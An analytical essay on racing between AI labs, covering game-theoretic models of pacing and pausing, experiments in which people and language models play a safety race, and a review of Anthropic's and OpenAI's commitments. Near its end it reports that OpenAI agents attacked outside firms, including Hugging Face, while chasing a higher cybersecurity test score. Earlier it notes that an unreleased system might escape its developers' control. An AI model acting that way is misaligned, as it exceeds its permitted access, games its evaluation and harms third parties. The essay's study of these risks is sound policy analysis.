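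Cooperation between labs isn't always safe, either. If a lab's own progress raises its profit fast enough (α greater than r + λ), both labs can earn more by taking turns racing past the threshold than by pacing.

### Why a leader would wait for a rival that keeps racing

Above the higher cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its follower never does. In this model only the more capable lab creates danger, so the follower adds no danger by racing until it catches up. If safety advances half as fast as a racing lab's capability, a leader with a six-month lead can stay on the threshold for a year before the follower catches up. At a hazard of 6 percent, that safe year raises the leader's payoff by about 1 percent, even if both labs race afterwards.

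The result resembles the outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which a front-runner pauses and a laggard races. The result depends on the follower being harmless, and a careless follower may not be. In Gan's model of a foreign rival, the follower's systems can cause a global catastrophe, and only the follower's own safety knowledge reduces that risk. A leader that paused in that model would still be exposed to the follower's mistakes.

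### What the labs can see

So far each lab has known immediately how capable the other is. In practice a lab may work on a system for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, and rivals see only the systems a lab has deployed.

A lab that secretly breaks a joint pace can race until its rival notices. If the joint pace is half of full speed and the rival takes six months to notice, the cheating lab gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so the cheating lab earns higher profits until disaster strikes. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

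The table applies the paper's formulas to the example. The middle column gives the largest lead, measured in full-speed work, that a leader on the threshold would give up to get joint pacing, assuming no lag.

| Hazard past the threshold | Largest lead a leader would give up | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| 2.5% a year | 13 months | 2.2 years |
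| 3% a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5% a year or more | Any | Any |

These lags look generous because profits in the example change slowly. If every rate, including the discount rate, were ten times higher, every duration in the table would be a tenth as long. Pacing at a hazard of 25 percent a year would then require a lag of less than three months.

Labs can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that each lab host an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The case for an evaluator may be stronger than the model implies, because the model assumes that undeployed systems are harmless. A real system might escape its developers' control or fall into the wrong hands before release.

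### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two labs that can stop advancing the frontier but can never restart. Advancing the frontier creates the danger, so the danger ends when both labs stop, and there is no safety research to wait for. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Fudenberg and Koh examine why such a pause might still be hard to arrange.

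If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, where a lab that stops knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. But that point is later than either lab would like. With the profit formula above and a hazard that rises as the frontier advances, a lab whose rival has stopped carries on until the hazard reaches α, or 10 percent a year. Both would have done better to stop together at α − β, or 4 percent. (These two figures come from combining the two models.) A lab that stops permanently can't threaten to start again if its rival carries on, so a reversible pause would give it more influence over its rival.

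Delays in learning that a rival has stopped make matters worse. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither lab ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short, each lab would prefer to be the second to stop, and the race goes slightly too far.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each lab suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and if it is high, two rational labs are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse. Each lab loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so labs that would have stopped at once may wait instead. Once detection is fast enough, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again.

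### Only one lab is careful

In both models, the labs are identical and maximise profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that counting social losses would make pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't solve the case in which only one lab counts them.

The objective introduced earlier, a lab's own profit minus L × P, is easy to add to the model if the extra loss L grows with what the lab stands to lose. A careful lab that treats a catastrophe as m times as bad as its own commercial loss behaves like a profit maximiser facing m times the hazard. If both labs had an m of 3, pacing would be possible at a hazard of 0.67 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The results below for a mixed pair apply the model's equations in this way and are not the paper's own.

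**The careful lab leads.** When m times the hazard is above 5 percent, it keeps to the threshold even against a rival that never stops. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, m must be more than 5. At that hazard, though, an ordinary rival will race on after drawing level, whatever the careful lab does. The careful lab's restraint gives a year without danger for every six months of lead, but once the rival has passed, the careful lab's speed no longer affects the danger.

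If the hazard is between 2 and 5 percent, one lab's concern can make much more difference. Two ordinary labs might race at that level because each expects the other to. But a lab that reliably keeps to the threshold whenever it is ahead gives its rival the safe alternative of staying just behind. With a hazard of 2.5 percent, staying just behind is worth almost 12.5 years of profit to the rival, compared with 11.8 for racing. Racing from a level start is then no longer an equilibrium, at least if the labs respond only to their current positions. An m of just over 2 is enough, which means the lab gives slightly more weight to everyone else's losses than to its own.

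**When the careful lab is the follower**, its own speed adds no danger, so its concern gives it no reason to slow down. It even has a reason to hurry, because a leader with a smaller lead has less to lose by waiting. At a hazard of 2.5 percent, an ordinary leader at the threshold will wait for a follower up to 13 months behind if it expects both labs to pace afterwards. If the follower is further back, the leader races forever. The follower's values matter only because they make it easier for the leader to believe that both labs will pace.

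In this model, a careful lab's values directly reduce the danger only when the lab is in front. The danger comes from how far the frontier has moved beyond what people know how to make safe, and only the leader can hold the frontier back. In the 2013 model, the danger came from the corners the leader cut to stay ahead, so with open information a careful lab's values reduced it only when the lab was in second place.

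Nobody seems to have published a full solution for the mixed pair. An extra loss that stayed fixed while the lab's profits grew would change the calculations. So would a third lab, which might keep racing after the other two slowed down. The safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the labs do, so a careful lab can't raise it by doing more safety research.

A harder problem is that the rival can't see m. A purely commercial lab could feign concern to persuade its rival to wait. If the results on trust in *Racing to Ruin* carry over, enough doubt about a careful lab's sincerity could keep both labs racing.

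### Do people return restraint?

These models show when a lab would benefit from answering restraint with restraint, but people may not behave that way. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on how people respond to a rival's last move.

Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. In each round, the players earned 1 point each if both chose the safe move and 2 points each if both chose the unsafe move. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won another 100 points, far more than players earned from the rounds.

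Only the winner, or both players in a tie, risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 percent reduced unsafe play by 8 percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation. At a maximum of 90 percent, a player who made unsafe moves at the average rate would lose everything about half the times they won. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test only the two higher levels and added the 10 percent level after seeing the first results.

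The opponent's last move better predicted what a player would do next. When a player's own last move was safe and the gap between the players was average, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. This suggests that people reciprocated both safe and unsafe moves.

However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make partners' moves similar even if neither was responding to the other. When the analysis allows for differences between pairs, as the preregistered type does, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

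The effect of falling behind was weaker and depended on the players' previous moves. When both had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this pattern did not hold after a player's own unsafe moves. In a simpler analysis that averages over these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to move unsafely. All the recorded factors together explain little of the variation in people's choices.

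Because each player's risk affected only that player, the experiment leaves out the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. It tests whether people copy a rival's caution while competing for a prize. If the danger were shared, people might match a rival's caution more often, since that caution would protect them too. They might also be tempted to leave all the caution to the rival.

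### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. They trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices to predict its next move. The table below covers people and six of the seven models. Its last column shows how much of the prediction depended on the opponent's previous move, rather than on the player's own previous move, the gap, the risk level or the round number.

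| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1–5 | Weight of opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. GPT-5-nano mostly made safe moves, also with little sign that it responded to its opponent's behaviour. Joint pacing relies on each lab speeding up again if the other does. A rival could have raced against GPT-5-nano without provoking a response, so it would have had no reason to return that restraint.

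Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to returning restraint. It made few unsafe moves, and its choices were strongly linked to its opponent's last move. Claude Opus 5's similar figure for this link is misleading. Pham and colleagues found that it played unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's last move only reflected the risk level.

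Claude Opus 5 was therefore far more sensitive to risk than people were. Gemini 3 Flash also responded strongly. Its share of unsafe moves fell from 100 percent at the lowest risk level to 54 percent at the highest.

The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues gave some of them a description of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-tolerant one raised the rate of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

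It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters changed how it played.

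Adding competitors had no steady effect on the rate of unsafe moves in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

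## A lab that believes it is safer than its rivals

If a lab believes that a less careful rival would otherwise build a dangerous system first, then the more it cares about preventing catastrophe, the faster it wants to go.

### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studies when two competing countries would deploy artificial general intelligence, and the equations apply equally well to two labs. Tan starts from the standard finance result that a firm often does best to wait and learn more when it can't reverse an investment and doesn't know what it will be worth. AI developers, however, are hurrying despite enormous uncertainty.

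In Tan's model, the value of AGI, V, changes at random over time. Whichever lab deploys first pays a cost, I, and ends the race. Its system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the system isn't safe, each lab suffers a loss of D. If it is, the leader gets V, apart from a share S that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

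follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, because a lab that holds back suffers just as much from its rival's failure as from its own. It therefore cancels when a lab compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π],

however large D is. Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. Compared with nobody launching, though, a launch has a positive expected value only when

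V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a lab launches even though it expects to end up worse off than if no lab had launched.

Tan gives no numerical example, so these numbers are invented. Suppose I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.8, and the winner takes everything. The preemption threshold is then 12.5, but a launch isn't worthwhile in itself until V reaches 37.5. If V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20.

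Both labs would be better off waiting, but each knows that if V rises above 37.5, launching first will bring a net gain. Just below that point, a lab would rather launch at a small loss than lose 20 when its rival launches first. The rival can anticipate this and launch slightly earlier, and repeating the same reasoning moves the launch forward to when V is only 12.5.

Tan notes that nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant the country is to strike. Gan's race also differs, because a lab that delays makes everyone safer. In Tan's comparison, a lab that holds back only lets its rival launch at the same moment, with the same risk.

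The reasoning depends on each lab expecting the other to jump. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a one-round game with similar payoffs. Building AI costs a player 1 unit and carries a 50 percent chance that both players lose the 10 units they own. If they survive, a lone builder takes the other's 10. On average, a lone builder loses 1 unit and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 6 on average. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. Evidence that a rival will wait can keep both out of the race, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

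Tan accepts part of this. If monitoring shows that a rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can safely wait. But if it shows that a rival is nearly ready, a lagging lab may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

### The Saviour's Trap

Now suppose a lab thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. With a winner-takes-all prize, the advantage of leading over following becomes

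πself × V − I + D × (πself − πrival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. The catastrophe no longer cancels, and a larger D now makes the lab keener to go first. It launches when

V > [I − D × (πself − πrival)] / πself.

The table continues the example. The lab believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe. In the third column, it also believes its rival's system is 70 percent likely to be safe. The last column gives the threshold that would maximise the two labs' combined payoff, which counts the loss to both.

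| Loss to each lab (D) | Launches above, if it thinks both are equally safe | Launches above, if it thinks its rival is less safe | Launch worthwhile in itself above | Best for both labs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

When D is 100, the lab launches no matter how little AGI is worth. When D is 200, it would accept a loss to launch a worthless system if that stopped its rival from launching. The labs that worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to race, which Tan calls the Saviour's Trap.

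The lab might be right. If a rival is about to launch a system with a 30 percent chance of disaster, launching one with a 20 percent chance is an improvement. But the lab's advantage shrinks as it hurries. Tan assumes that π, the probability that a system is safe, equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes the system safer. If λ is 0.4 a year, four years of research make a system 80 percent likely to be safe, and three years make it 70 percent likely. So if the lab launched after three years instead of four to beat its rival, its system would have the same 30 percent chance of disaster as the rival's.

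Tan's remedies also work less well on such a lab. One is to give the follower part of the prize. In the example with a D of 100, a 40 percent share raises an ordinary lab's threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the best level for both. The self-confident lab's threshold stays at zero, because it isn't racing for the prize. (This case and the next extend Tan's equations and are not in the paper.)

The other remedy requires a lab to pay a deposit before launch, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. Tan finds that the right deposit for an ordinary lab is twice D, or 200. The self-confident lab would need to deposit 250. Tan concedes that for a global catastrophe, even twice D is more than any company or government could pay.

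A smaller accident that made everyone take catastrophe more seriously wouldn't help by itself either. It would raise D, which lowers the self-confident lab's preemption threshold and has no effect on an ordinary lab's. The accident would slow the self-confident lab only if it also made that lab less confident in its own precautions.

### When racing lowers the risk

Whether a lab should act on its confidence depends on how much its speed improves its chance of winning and how much danger that speed creates. Racing lowers the overall risk only if

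**gain in the chance of winning × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by faster racing.**

Suppose the rival's system would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the lab's own would have a 20 percent chance. Racing raises the lab's chance of winning from 25 to 50 percent, which lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points, from 27.5 to 25 percent. But if the faster race makes every system 3 points more dangerous, the overall risk is 28 percent, and the lab would have done better not to race.

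The result depends heavily on the lab's estimate of its own risk. If its true risk is 28 percent instead of 20, the benefit is only 0.5 points. Nobody can currently measure the risk of an unbuilt system accurately enough to tell those two figures apart. Estimating a rival's position is also hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

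Part of the added risk comes from the lab's own shortcuts. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, derives a rule for how much safety a lab should give up. It should move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning)

is less than the fraction of expected value it would lose if its rival won. A lab that cares only about avoiding catastrophe, and is 80 percent safe against a rival's 70 percent, would lose one eighth. If it has an even chance of winning, another five points of that chance are worth at most one point of safety.

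The essay also considers a lab that can partly or fully copy a reckless rival. As the lab copies more, its chance of winning rises steadily to one half and its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. The essay was originally wrong about how far the lab should go, and a reader corrected it in the comments. In the corrected answer, the lab should cut safety only until its chance of winning reaches 25 percent, and shouldn't cut it at all if it starts above that. This holds however reckless the rival is, provided the rival doesn't respond.

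For example, if a lab that is 80 percent safe has a 10 percent chance of winning against a rival that is 20 percent safe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 74 percent. Cutting the lab's safety to 57.5 percent raises its chance of winning to 25 percent and lowers the overall risk to about 71 percent. Cutting its safety to the rival's level raises the risk to 80 percent, because the two labs are then equally dangerous.

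But rivals do respond, and their responses are the other source of added risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefit of winning. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from their race experiment that policy should reduce the incentive to answer one unsafe move with another, because better information about the danger may not be enough.

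Gan's model gives a rough idea of how the benefit of a safer winner compares with the harm of a faster race. In the baseline with three evenly matched labs, arriving a month earlier raises one lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, but lowers everyone's chance of surviving the race by about 2.8 percent of its previous value. We can add a final stage in which the winner's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful lab wins and a 30 percent chance if a rival does. The careful lab's extra chance of winning then raises the chance of a safe outcome at that stage by only about 0.24 percent of its previous value, roughly a twelfth of the 2.8 percent loss from arriving earlier.

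Even if the careful lab's own system were perfectly safe, that month would be justified only if its rivals' systems had more than about a 75 percent chance of causing disaster. The careful lab would have a better case if safety research were less productive than Gan assumes.

### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

Suppose two labs each put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if they win and 30 percent if the other does. At least one of them must be wrong. Each also expects that racing would raise its chance of winning by 25 points, which by its own estimates lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points, and would add 1.5 points of risk. Each therefore expects racing to reduce the risk by one point, so both race. Their chances of winning end up unchanged, and the risk is 3 points higher than if neither had raced.

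In *Time* in 2023, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and Bob may be thinking the same.

Good intentions and unbiased estimates don't solve this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, but each estimates the action's value with a random error. The action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

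Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of error below zero. By their formula, one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

The model assumes that the action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, so it applies better to deciding whether a type of system is safe enough to release than to a lab's claim that it is safer than others. But optimism may also explain that claim. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a lab that believes safety is cheap thinks it can reach a given level of safety with less investment, so the lab most confident in its precautions could be the one that has spent the least on them.

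A lab can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence when others could act too. Suppose that possible actions are as likely to be good as bad, and that their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. A lone decision-maker should then act on any positive estimate. With two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least as large as the typical error.

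Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference settled the safety rules in February 1975. But a pause that needs every lab's consent has the reverse problem, since the lab most pessimistic about the pause can block it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to the majority might have prevented much past progress. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a reason to reject their advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They also suggest that people used to defer to authority too much, so a bias towards acting alone could have been useful then even if it isn't now. A mistaken launch that nobody can reverse is also worse than most mistakes mavericks have made.

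### Other reasons to stay at the frontier

A careful lab at the frontier could do some good even if it never beats its rivals. The three usual arguments, which each need different evidence, are that it can study the strongest models, influence how the industry behaves, and earn the money to pay for both.

The argument from safety research is that the most dangerous properties may appear only in the most capable systems. Judging this argument requires measuring how much more researchers learn from the newest model than from one a year older, and how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because the lab builds new models. It also requires knowing how much of the research rivals use, since a lab could do useful safety work while its models trail theirs.

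Grace's spreadsheet model includes this. In one case, a lab faces a rival that spends nothing on safety, and half of the lab's safety work also protects the rival. The lab's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. In the earlier example with risks of 20 and 30 percent, if the lab gave up on winning but lowered its rival's risk to 27 percent, the overall risk would be 27 percent, compared with 28 percent if it raced.

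The main objection is that a lab can't take back a speed-up, since others can build on a method once they know it works. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an online essay, argues that even a small early advance can bring dangerous AI much closer, because progress compounds.

A critic in the comments pointed out that this isn't true under ordinary exponential growth. A discovery then saves only the time that everyone else would have needed to make the same progress. If capability doubles every six months, a sudden 10 percent improvement brings every later milestone forward by about 25 days, whenever it happens. The essay's graph showed a much larger jump, equal to at least a third of the time left.

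The objection is stronger if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose capability grows at a rate proportional to its square and would reach a very high level in five years. A 10 percent improvement in capability today would bring that date forward by about five and a half months, while the same improvement a year before that date would bring it forward by only about one month. A careful lab's early contributions would then do the most harm.

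Defenders of frontier work reply that some speed-ups are partly offset later. If existing models have undiscovered abilities, finding them now makes later progress less sudden and gives society longer to adjust. But another commenter noted that this is clearly good only if someone would have found them anyway, and if finding them early neither attracts new investment nor leads to further discoveries. An impressive new product from a well-known lab is unlikely to meet those conditions.

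Influence on industry norms and law could matter more than winning. In the test above, where the lab and its rival differ by 10 points of risk, lowering every lab's risk by one point reduces the overall risk as much as raising the lab's chance of winning by 10 points. Measuring this influence would require identifying rules and practices that exist because the lab is at the frontier, estimating how much they lower risk at other labs, and checking whether they survive when they become expensive. The effect of any rules the lab weakened to protect its own business would have to be subtracted.

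Several labs could reason this way. Each would speed up the race further, but they would have to share the influence they joined it to gain. In reply, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that all the developers wish they could slow down and feel forced to race. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, that many of them want to race. If so, most of the others wouldn't stay out because a careful lab did.

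That weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that joining helps. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. A city that knows others are doing this still doesn't know whether its own horse holds treasure or soldiers. Similarly, determined rivals are less likely to copy the lab's restraint, but their determination doesn't make the lab's own system any safer.

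The case for revenue depends on how much capability research each additional dollar pays for, and how much safety work that would not have happened otherwise. If a lab divided new compute as the labs in Gan's baseline do, it would put ten times as much into capability research as into safety research. The extra money would reduce risk only if the safety research lowered risk by more than the capability research raised it, or if the lab spent the money very differently.

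The argument from revenue is also the one most open to self-serving belief, because the people who make it may become rich if others accept it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues more broadly that money and prestige reward people for finding reasons to advance AI, so no one should accept such a reason without overwhelming evidence.

The critic in the comments, who had worked in two safety research groups, described nearly the opposite pressures there: discomfort at possibly contributing to a disaster, and colleagues who approved of safety work and disapproved of capabilities work. The critic also objected that demanding more evidence is no substitute for refuting an argument. Both points are reasonable, but a company that needs investors and pays its staff in shares has financial pressures that a research group may not.

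Bias doesn't make a lab's belief false, and a lab that is safer would gain from having outsiders confirm it. Outsiders could compare its precautions with its rivals' and estimate how much its releases speed those rivals up. The lab could also state in advance what result would make it stop racing. Without such a commitment, it could find another reason to continue after an unfavourable estimate.

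## What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Nobody can observe what a profit-maximising lab in Anthropic's or OpenAI's place would have done, so restraint is hard to prove. Outsiders can still check whether an act slowed the company down or reduced its revenue, and whether rivals slowed down too or took what it gave up. They can also ask whether reputation or legal risk would have led an ordinary company to do the same.

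### The founding promises

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. The company was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

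If OpenAI kept this promise, it would leave the race and help a lab it trusted. But OpenAI itself judges which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it has kept competing. In September 2026, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. That month OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A purely commercial company could have made the same promise with little risk to its business, since it would never have to agree that the conditions were met.

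Anthropic's founding case involves staying in the race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, restates it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company can lower the risk from everyone's models by setting an example. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which other companies can adopt the safety techniques the careful company publishes and have to match its practices to attract the best staff.

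When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the race models, this is one way Anthropic is trying to make safety levels strategic complements.

Amodei says that setting an example doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which would be the Saviour's Trap. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which applies similar reasoning to countries. He concedes that a lab's example works better when the lab is ahead, but that being ahead accelerates the field.

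In reply, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. The harm from the second race outweighs the benefit of the first if even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent.

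Amodei gives no figures for how far rivals have changed or how much Anthropic's progress has sped them up, so readers can't weigh one effect against the other. They also can't infer motive from the hiring story, because if talented people prefer a responsible employer, a profit-maximising lab would also want to be known as one.

### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risk, took effect in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the precautions each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

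Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, it replaced the fixed trigger with more flexible responses, and one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap. It also provides for risk reports with external review and has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to *TIME*, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The appendix remains in *Responsible Scaling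 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have behaved like the restrained lab in Gan's experiment, which slows down regardless of what its rivals do. The new promise to delay applies only when Anthropic leads. That condition makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's, one lab's restraint lowers the risk even if its rivals keep racing. If Gan is right, the executive was too pessimistic about the effect of acting alone.

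This change sacrificed neither speed nor revenue, and it removed a promise that might have required sacrificing both. The policy's text is consistent with either a profit motive or a safety motive. A profit-maximising lab would want to drop such a pledge as it came close to constraining the lab. A safety-motivated lab might also drop it if it believed that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies.

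Some defenders of the change say that the pledge was meant to become the basis for regulation, and that by 2026 this had become very unlikely. Some critics reply that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision always depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. If so, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to. But the new promise also depends on its leaders' judgement of who is ahead and how serious the risk is.

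### Asking for laws

In 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft.

Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers would be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

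Amodei also said he had not wanted detailed rules sooner because Anthropic had learned from its own policy that a company with a rigid list of requirements could spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that mattered little and still miss some of the biggest risks. He added that a company can revise a voluntary policy, but a law is much harder to change. That flexibility is a drawback for a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint, because Anthropic could later relax it.

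Also in June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. All the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the suggestion was genuine and said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

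The critics had better evidence in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Both provisions were weaker than what Amodei had proposed in June. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

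In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger than its rival in some ways and weaker in others. It would have displaced so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states would be free to exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on state law and liability.

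Lobbying for a law doesn't slow a lab until the law passes, and the law may still benefit the lab after that. Gan's payoff formula implies that each lab's expected value would more than triple if all three moved from racing to the common rule, because they would be far more likely to survive. A profit-maximising lab that believed those numbers would also ask for regulation.

The terms of a proposal are more informative. A commercial lab would presumably prefer light enforcement and a single federal standard in place of stricter state ones, and the leaked bill was closer to that than either of Amodei's essays was. Perhaps the bill reflected what the company wanted, or what it thought Congress would pass. The company's explanation that the wording was imprecise applies to the bill's treatment of state laws, but not to its high bar for blocking a model.

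### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 a security failure at OpenAI made slowing down a more practical question. A swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause slowed OpenAI somewhat, but almost any company would stop to investigate after its product had attacked other firms.

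On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

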